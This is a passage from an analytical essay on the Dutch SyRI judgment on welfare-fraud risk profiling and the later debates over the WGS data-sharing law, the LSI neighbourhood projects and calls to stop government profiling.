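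This meant that people with a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and people without one could not find out whether the authorities had processed their data on proper grounds. The court held that deleting the data promptly did not solve this second problem. It thus recognised that people whom SyRI had checked and cleared also had something to complain about, which supports Wisman's view that the search itself matters. The court also found it plausible that, without adequate privacy protection, people would be less willing to give the government their data (a chilling effect). Wisman has made the same prediction, but neither he nor the court offered evidence for it.

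The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model, or at least to the absence of "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", but they did not prohibit secret models. They also refused to order the state to disclose the models used in G.A.L.O.P. II and Capelle aan den IJssel, because the claimants could seek disclosure in the administrative courts and the unlawfulness of the legislation did not entitle them to see the models.

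On the principle of purpose limitation, the court disagreed with the Platform's 2018 view that the purposes in the SUWI Act were too broad. It found them specific enough and accepted parliament's choice of so many areas for cooperation. But it saw a problem in combining those purposes with so much data. Like the Council of State, the judges found it hard to imagine personal data that SyRI could not process.

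Data minimisation therefore depended on a weak check before each project. Each participating body judged only whether its own data were necessary. No independent party had to judge beforehand whether linking all the files was proportionate. The LSI could not serve as this independent check, because its advice did not bind the minister and its members had their own interest in fighting fraud. The labour and social affairs inspectorate had a seat in the LSI, could take part in a project and made the final selection of people to investigate.

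The state argued that one data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks, had covered the whole law. The court was not persuaded, because the study predated the GDPR and the state had not explained why it could not assess each project when there were only five. Appelman and colleagues note that the court did not find a violation on this ground alone.

This part of the judgment is close to Wisman's argument about pooled power, but the court asked for less than he does. The judges objected to pooling so much data without independent review, but they did not object to pooling itself or consider risk profiles in themselves contrary to Article 8. They set aside the older rulings of the Central Appeals Tribunal because those cases involved limited sets of data and profiles with objective criteria.

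### Discrimination

The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. The coalition, supported by FNV and Alston, had argued that extra investigations confirm a neighbourhood's bad name and stigmatise its residents, even those without a risk report. The judges held that using SyRI only in "problem districts" was not necessarily disproportionate or otherwise contrary to Article 8.

The judges saw a risk that the system would unintentionally make links based on bias, for example against people with a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because the model was secret, they could not tell whether the state had done enough to neutralise this risk. The analysts' review did not reassure them, because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret.

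The court thus treated discrimination as another reason to demand transparency. Appelman and colleagues point out that it did so under Article 8 rather than Article 14, which prohibits discrimination. They welcome the attention to social harm but warn that this approach can make discrimination look like a technical fault. The state could still use a fully public model to send investigators only to poor neighbourhoods, and a court would then have to decide whether the state had a good enough reason.

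Publishing the indicators might not reveal the problem. Çapkurt and Schuurmans imagine a model that treats owning a pet as a sign of honesty, on the assumption that pet owners are caring. People with a migration background have pets less often on average, so the model would clear fewer of them even though no indicator refers to origin. To discover this, someone has to analyse whom the model selects. One method is to use sensitive personal data while designing the model, which is hard to reconcile with a demand that the state use less data. Rachovitsa and Johann (2022), in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, doubt whether data protection law, human rights law and rules on algorithmic accountability are well suited to addressing discriminatory effects.

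### Wisman's claim of vindication

The court fully accepted only one of the three objections to SyRI that Wisman raised in his interview with the Asser Institute, although he said the ruling had vindicated the coalition on all major fundamental points. It agreed with him on proportionality and left foreseeability open. On necessity it agreed only in part. It accepted the need for an instrument like SyRI but found the interference unnecessary because the safeguards were too weak.

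The court did not rule on Wisman's objection to treating people as suspects in advance. It did not assess the claims under Article 6 of the Convention, on the right to a fair trial, or Article 13, on the right to an effective remedy. Article 6 includes both the presumption of innocence and equality of arms. The judges did accept the main practical point of the Platform's complaint about equality of arms, finding that people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. But the judgment does not forbid the state to search people's data before it suspects them.

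Wisman's statement describes the outcome more accurately. The coalition had told the court that it mainly wanted the SyRI legislation to lose its binding effect, and it achieved this for the provisions specific to SyRI. The general provision that lets authorities form alliances and exchange data to combat fraud remained in force. The court also declined to order the destruction of all data collected through SyRI, because it found that request too general.

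The coalition made bolder claims than Wisman in its press release, which Privacy First published. It announced that the state could no longer combine citizens' data without a well-founded suspicion, but the judgment contains no such rule. The lawyers, Ekker and Linders, said that the court had confirmed a violation of EU law, although the court had expressly left the specific GDPR claims undecided. Wisman and Hendrickx were closer to the judgment when they conceded in April that profiling is difficult to reject outright.

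### How far the ruling reaches

Legal scholars dispute how the court read a transparency principle into Article 8, a step on which the victory depends. Article 8 contains no separate requirement of transparency, and the court took the principle from EU law. It reasoned that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives at least as much protection as the Convention, and sometimes more. It concluded that the minimum protection under Article 8 includes the EU's general principles of data protection.

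Dommering calls this circular. The Charter follows the Convention where the two overlap, but in his view the Charter's extra protection does not carry over to the Convention, which belongs to a separate legal order. He thinks the court should also have found a breach of the Charter and the GDPR principles. Appelman and colleagues also find the step poorly justified, and suggest that it let the judges avoid a technical analysis of the GDPR. Çapkurt and Schuurmans question why it was necessary but welcome the result, because it gives people more protection.

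The state did not appeal, so no higher court examined this reasoning. Another public body could contest it in a later case, but would gain little, because the GDPR applies directly to Dutch authorities.

The ruling also gives limited guidance on what a lawful system would look like. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, observe that it concerns the circumstances of one case and offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general. Çapkurt and Schuurmans explain that a court sets the limits of legality and does not have to design an acceptable alternative. The state had also disclosed too little for the judges to be more specific. Dommering doubted that the coalition had stopped SyRI at all. The state was considering a version with more safeguards, and he expected politicians to keep setting the direction while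 paying closer attention to privacy rules.

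## Whether legal safeguards can make risk profiling acceptable

The 2020 SyRI judgment removed the legal basis for one instrument and left the authorities free to profile people in other ways. The Dutch government concluded that it needed a better instrument with stronger safeguards. But *Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the state commission Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, calls on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. Wisman's position in 2020 lay somewhere between the two. He had conceded that some profiling may be legitimate, but he and the coalition fought the WGS, the largest data-sharing law the government proposed after the judgment.

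### The government's answer

Tamara van Ark gave the government's view in her letter declining to appeal, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2020). She read the judgment as allowing the state to link data and use algorithms against fraud, and concluded that SyRI had failed because it protected privacy too weakly. She planned to ask SyRI's users what had gone wrong and to develop a new instrument with them and outside experts. Ordinary enforcement, including risk-based supervision and the joint projects under the LSI, would continue.

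She also admitted that SyRI had not proved efficient or effective, which she gave as part of her reason for not appealing. No projects were running, and nobody had asked for a new one for some time. Wisman had used newspaper reports to make the same point about results, and the responsible ministry now confirmed it.

Less than a week later the government submitted the WGS to parliament. The coalition called this astonishing in a letter to the cabinet, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), arguing that by not appealing, the government had shown that it agreed with the court. The decision not to appeal does not establish that, because a government can also make it when it thinks the instrument is not worth defending.

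The bill gave a legal basis to four existing partnerships: the Financial Expertise Centre, an information exchange on criminal and unexplained wealth, the regional centres against organised crime, and the "care and safety houses", where care providers, municipalities and the justice authorities discuss individual cases. The LSI is not among them, so the nickname "Super SyRI" is a little misleading. But the bill also allowed the government to create more partnerships by decree, including ones against large-scale misuse of public benefits.

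Wisman's main objection to the WGS, which Privacy First published in May 2020, was that it would also open up data held by private parties, whereas SyRI had used only government files. He said that all personal data would become "fair game for mass surveillance". That claim fits the power to create new partnerships best, because the bill didn't specify who would take part in them or what data they would use. For the four existing partnerships the claim is less accurate, since the bill listed the categories of data that each could use.

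### The comparison with the benefits scandal

The coalition told the cabinet that the childcare benefits scandal showed the results of such methods. The Dutch benefits authorities had falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports, the accusations were based partly on a machine learning model that illegally used dual nationality as a risk characteristic. More than 20,000 parents suffered harm ranging from bankruptcy to trauma, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

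Besides the problem of nationality, the tax administration worked on the principle "high allowance, high risk", according to the Staatscommissie. People with the lowest incomes are entitled to the highest allowances, so the rule singled out the poor without using any data about their neighbourhood or origin.

The coalition stressed that the analyses were opaque and discriminatory, and that parents who asked for their files received mostly blacked-out pages. The comparison with SyRI and the WGS is fair on secrecy. But profiling alone does not explain why so many parents were ruined. Under a 2013 law, the government treated any culpable failure to provide information as fraud, although the Council of State had advised it to reserve the word for deceit in which intent can be presumed. People who made a mistake on a form then faced repayment and heavy fines. This supports Wisman's objection to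 punishing honest mistakes. It also means better rules on profiling would have prevented only part of the damage.

### The safeguards in the WGS

The lower house adopted an amended bill in December 2020. The Council of State describes its safeguards in an opinion for the Senate, the Raad van State's *Verzoek om voorlichting met betrekking tot het wetsvoorstel Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2021):

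- a committee assesses whether each new form of data processing is lawful
- each partnership undergoes periodic privacy audits and publishes an annual report
- partnerships must explain to the public which patterns and indicators they use, without the exception that the government had wanted
- they may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check
- parliament has a say before new participants join

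The rules on indicators and algorithms address the SyRI court's main objection quite directly. Another amendment, however, weakened the safeguards by allowing the partnerships to share their results with one another.

In 2019 the Council advised the government not to submit the bill in its original form, but its 2021 opinion was much more favourable. It considered the bill a clear improvement because the partnerships were already exchanging data without a legal basis, and it argued that a state under the rule of law must also fight serious crime. But the Council admitted that no law could rule out all the risks. It therefore relied heavily on professional staff with legal expertise, who would have to feel free to depart from an algorithm's results.

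The Council still wanted parliament to regulate the essentials of any new partnership. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in February 2023, the minister of justice promised to limit the power to create partnerships by decree to emergencies, with a bill to follow as soon as possible. She also said that a partnership could start processing someone's data only if there were clear and objective signs of a risk, though these did not have to amount to suspicion of an offence. This is more than SyRI required, but whether it satisfies the Platform's "Why me?" test depends on what counts as a sign.

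In an unsigned response to the draft decree that would put the safeguards into practice, Platform Burgerrechten refused to comment article by article, because doing so would imply that safeguards could repair the law. Its best argument is that the draft let the participants themselves decide whether an exception to the duty to inform people applied, even though any challenge depends on that duty. The Platform also pointed out that some safeguards, such as an article requiring participants to supply only data they process lawfully, merely repeated existing law.

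It quoted a 2018 master's thesis in which a coordinator of one such partnership said that the tax administration would pursue a business owner of little importance to it because the municipality wanted to be rid of him. This is one remark in one interview, but it shows an abuse that data protection rules would hardly catch. Even if every file were accurate and every transfer lawful, the tax administration would still be using its powers for the municipality's purposes.

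The coalition made its last appeal on 14 May 2024, a week before the planned Senate debate. The SyRI-coalitie's *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) names Wisman as chair of the Platform and as the contact person, but the letter was written on behalf of all the claimants. The coalition warned that partners could share suspicions and blacklists as well as facts, that a single participant could block a person's request to see the data, and that the authorities could coordinate their measures to punish people without a criminal court. It also objected to the Council's trust in professional practice, because tax officials had kept secret blacklists under the same kind of practice.

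That last objection is hard to answer, because the Council had made the acceptability of the law depend on how well officials would apply it, and the benefits scandal was largely a failure of officials. The claim about punishment goes too far, because people can still challenge a fine or a stopped benefit in court. They may be unable to show, however, that several authorities had agreed on their measures beforehand.

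The bill became law. The data protection authority had wanted judges to review the partnerships' data exchange and profiling, but the Staatscommissie notes that the final text instead gives the authorities more responsibility for checking themselves. The SyRI court had objected to a similar lack of independent review. By May 2026 the commission was citing the WGS as one of the laws that let authorities refuse people access to their data.

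### The neighbourhood projects after SyRI

Joint projects against welfare fraud did not need the WGS, and Van Ark had said that they would continue. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos investigated them after asking the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The city used them only in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood. Documents then showed that the national benefit and tax authorities were also involved, and that the LSI had selected dozens of other poor neighbourhoods in the same way.

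Besides the indicators about single mothers and partners abroad, the authorities analysed age, gender, water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts and debts. Some project plans mentioned a risk model that the national benefits authorities used to flag suspicious addresses. Lighthouse Reports later confirmed that this was the same algorithm that was used in the benefits scandal. In Zaandam, the authorities had picked a single apartment building. The mother who described the search of her family's laundry said the inspectors had told her to cooperate or risk losing her benefits.

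Wisman, as chair of the Platform, told the journalists that "after the SyRI ruling, these practices simply continued". Carola Schouten, the minister responsible, announced an external review, which she and a colleague promised parliament in the 2022–23 session.

The ministry commissioned the review, *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024), from the research firm Pro Facto. The researchers studied documents, interviewed the participating bodies and outside experts, examined four projects in detail and discussed their findings with two groups that included people from the target population. The method they describe differs from SyRI because each body searches its own data by its own criteria, and no software compares everyone's linked files with one risk model in a central pool. A body raises a case with the others only if it sees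 a benefit in working with them.

Wisman's comment therefore needs some qualification. Authorities kept selecting poor neighbourhoods and using indicators that residents did not know about. But at least by the time of the review, the LSI's method did not include the central linking that the court had ruled on.

Because the partners search separately, none of them can see how the others select cases. One partner could use a discriminatory profile to select a case, describe it in neutral words, and pass it on without anyone noticing.

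Pro Facto concluded that the projects largely met the legal requirements on privacy. That seems generous, because the partners gave too little explicit attention to the Article 8 requirement that a project be necessary, and their standard evaluation form did not cover whether the project had really been needed.

The researchers were much more critical about discrimination. The LSI had no specific procedures to prevent it, and nobody monitored whether the criteria made some groups appear too often. Officials asked about the risk thought mainly of nationality and ethnic origin, and less of neutral criteria with unequal effects. The LSI's own template for privacy assessments listed the risks that a project could stigmatise a neighbourhood and make insurance or loans harder to get. One remedy it listed was that the partners select by address and not by vulnerable group, which does not help much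 when all the addresses are in a poor neighbourhood.

Since December 2023, a body has needed a positive opinion from its data protection officer before using an indicator in a new project. Some municipalities deliberately used very few indicators, such as an apparently empty home with unusual water consumption. In one project, the partners informed people in the sector about the rules instead of enforcing them. These examples suggest that officials can use the method more cautiously, but whether they do depends on who runs the project.

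### What agencies do with their selection tools

The SyRI court left open whether selecting people by computer could count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The state's own lawyer later thought it probably could. In October 2024 the data protection authority advised that agencies need no special legislation as long as there is meaningful human intervention before any consequences for the person. Its other conditions included investigating and preventing discrimination and telling people enough about the selection.

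*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agencies meet these conditions, using a questionnaire sent to 86 public service bodies and group discussions with eleven. Only 36 bodies completed the questionnaire, so the researchers treat their findings as indicative. They could not establish whether the tools were based on validated statistical research. The agencies generally had not explicitly considered discrimination when developing or managing the tools. All eleven checked their tools periodically, but some checked only that the software worked. Some agencies were still finding out which tools they had.

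Many of the agencies said that being selected does not affect how an official then assesses the person. If that is true, false positives are much less objectionable, because people wrongly selected would only go through an ordinary check. But Drouen and colleagues did not test this claim in practice, and the Michigan reversals are a reason to doubt it.

The Staatscommissie cites a case from outside welfare as evidence that agencies cannot be left to regulate themselves. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The service received warnings about possible discrimination in 2020 but took no concrete measures. It stopped using OxRec immediately when the justice inspectorate concluded in February 2026 that the algorithm broke the ban on discrimination.

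### The case for stopping

The commission's call covers current and planned profiling by the government. It argues that profiling often leads to discrimination, that people can hardly defend themselves against it, and that agencies seldom show that it works. It recommends random checks, or checks on everyone.

Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the responsible subcommittee, went further in an interview with his university, UvA. He said that, according to research, random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. This cannot be true of every model. In the invented neighbourhood used earlier, the model flagged 630 people, of whom 140 had irregularities. Officials drawing names at random would have to check about 7,000 of the 10,000 residents to find as many, and 6,860 of those checked would have done nothing wrong.

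Random checks spread the burden equally, but they impose a much larger total burden to catch the same number of offenders. That may be acceptable if a check is a letter, but much less so if it is a home visit. Ghebreab's claim is more plausible if nobody has validated the model, or if the aim is to get people to follow the rules rather than to catch as many offenders as possible. For the second case, the commission cites a theoretical argument that if the authorities concentrate on one group, everyone else can expect fewer checks and may be more willing to break the rules.

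Others would rather regulate risk profiling. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it lawful only if an agency makes the greatest possible effort to prevent discrimination, and wants legislation and binding supervision to enforce this. A draft technical standard of March 2026 would require agencies to consult the people affected and get an independent audit before using a profile. The commission welcomes these standards but doubts that existing practice can meet them. It would allow profiling to return if the government proved that it was necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether profiling may continue in the meantime, and who has to prove what. In 2024 Amnesty made a demand similar to the commission's, but only for algorithms that look for fraud in social schemes, which it wanted switched off until the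 government could guarantee equal treatment.

In March 2026, the interior minister announced a bill to extend the general equal treatment act to more government action. At present, people can complain to the Institute about an official measure, such as selection for a check, only if the case concerns race and social security. The act does not list poverty as a ground of discrimination, so unless the bill adds it, the extension would do little for residents who believe the authorities selected them because their neighbourhood is poor.

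The commission and Wisman share several objections, above all to secrecy and to purposes that keep expanding. But the commission argues mainly from equality, while Wisman argued from the power of the state and the position of people under no suspicion. This difference matters when judging the alternatives to profiling. Checking everyone treats people equally and at least allows a full answer to anyone who asks "Why me?", but it also means searching the data of thousands of innocent people. Wisman's own proposal to check "at the gate" is in effect a check on every applicant, so on this point his position is close to the commission's.

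The commission goes further on profiling itself than Wisman and Hendrickx did in 2020, because it wants existing systems switched off before anyone discusses how to improve them. It is even sceptical of profiling meant to help people, because those who depend on the state would again be observed, and agencies could later use the same data to punish them.

The commission also wants a central supervisor to look for cumulative discrimination, in which several agencies keep selecting the same people. No agency can detect this from its own files alone. A supervisor could compare figures for groups, but to follow individuals it would have to link the agencies' records of whom they had selected. This would create another pool of sensitive data of the kind Wisman warned against.
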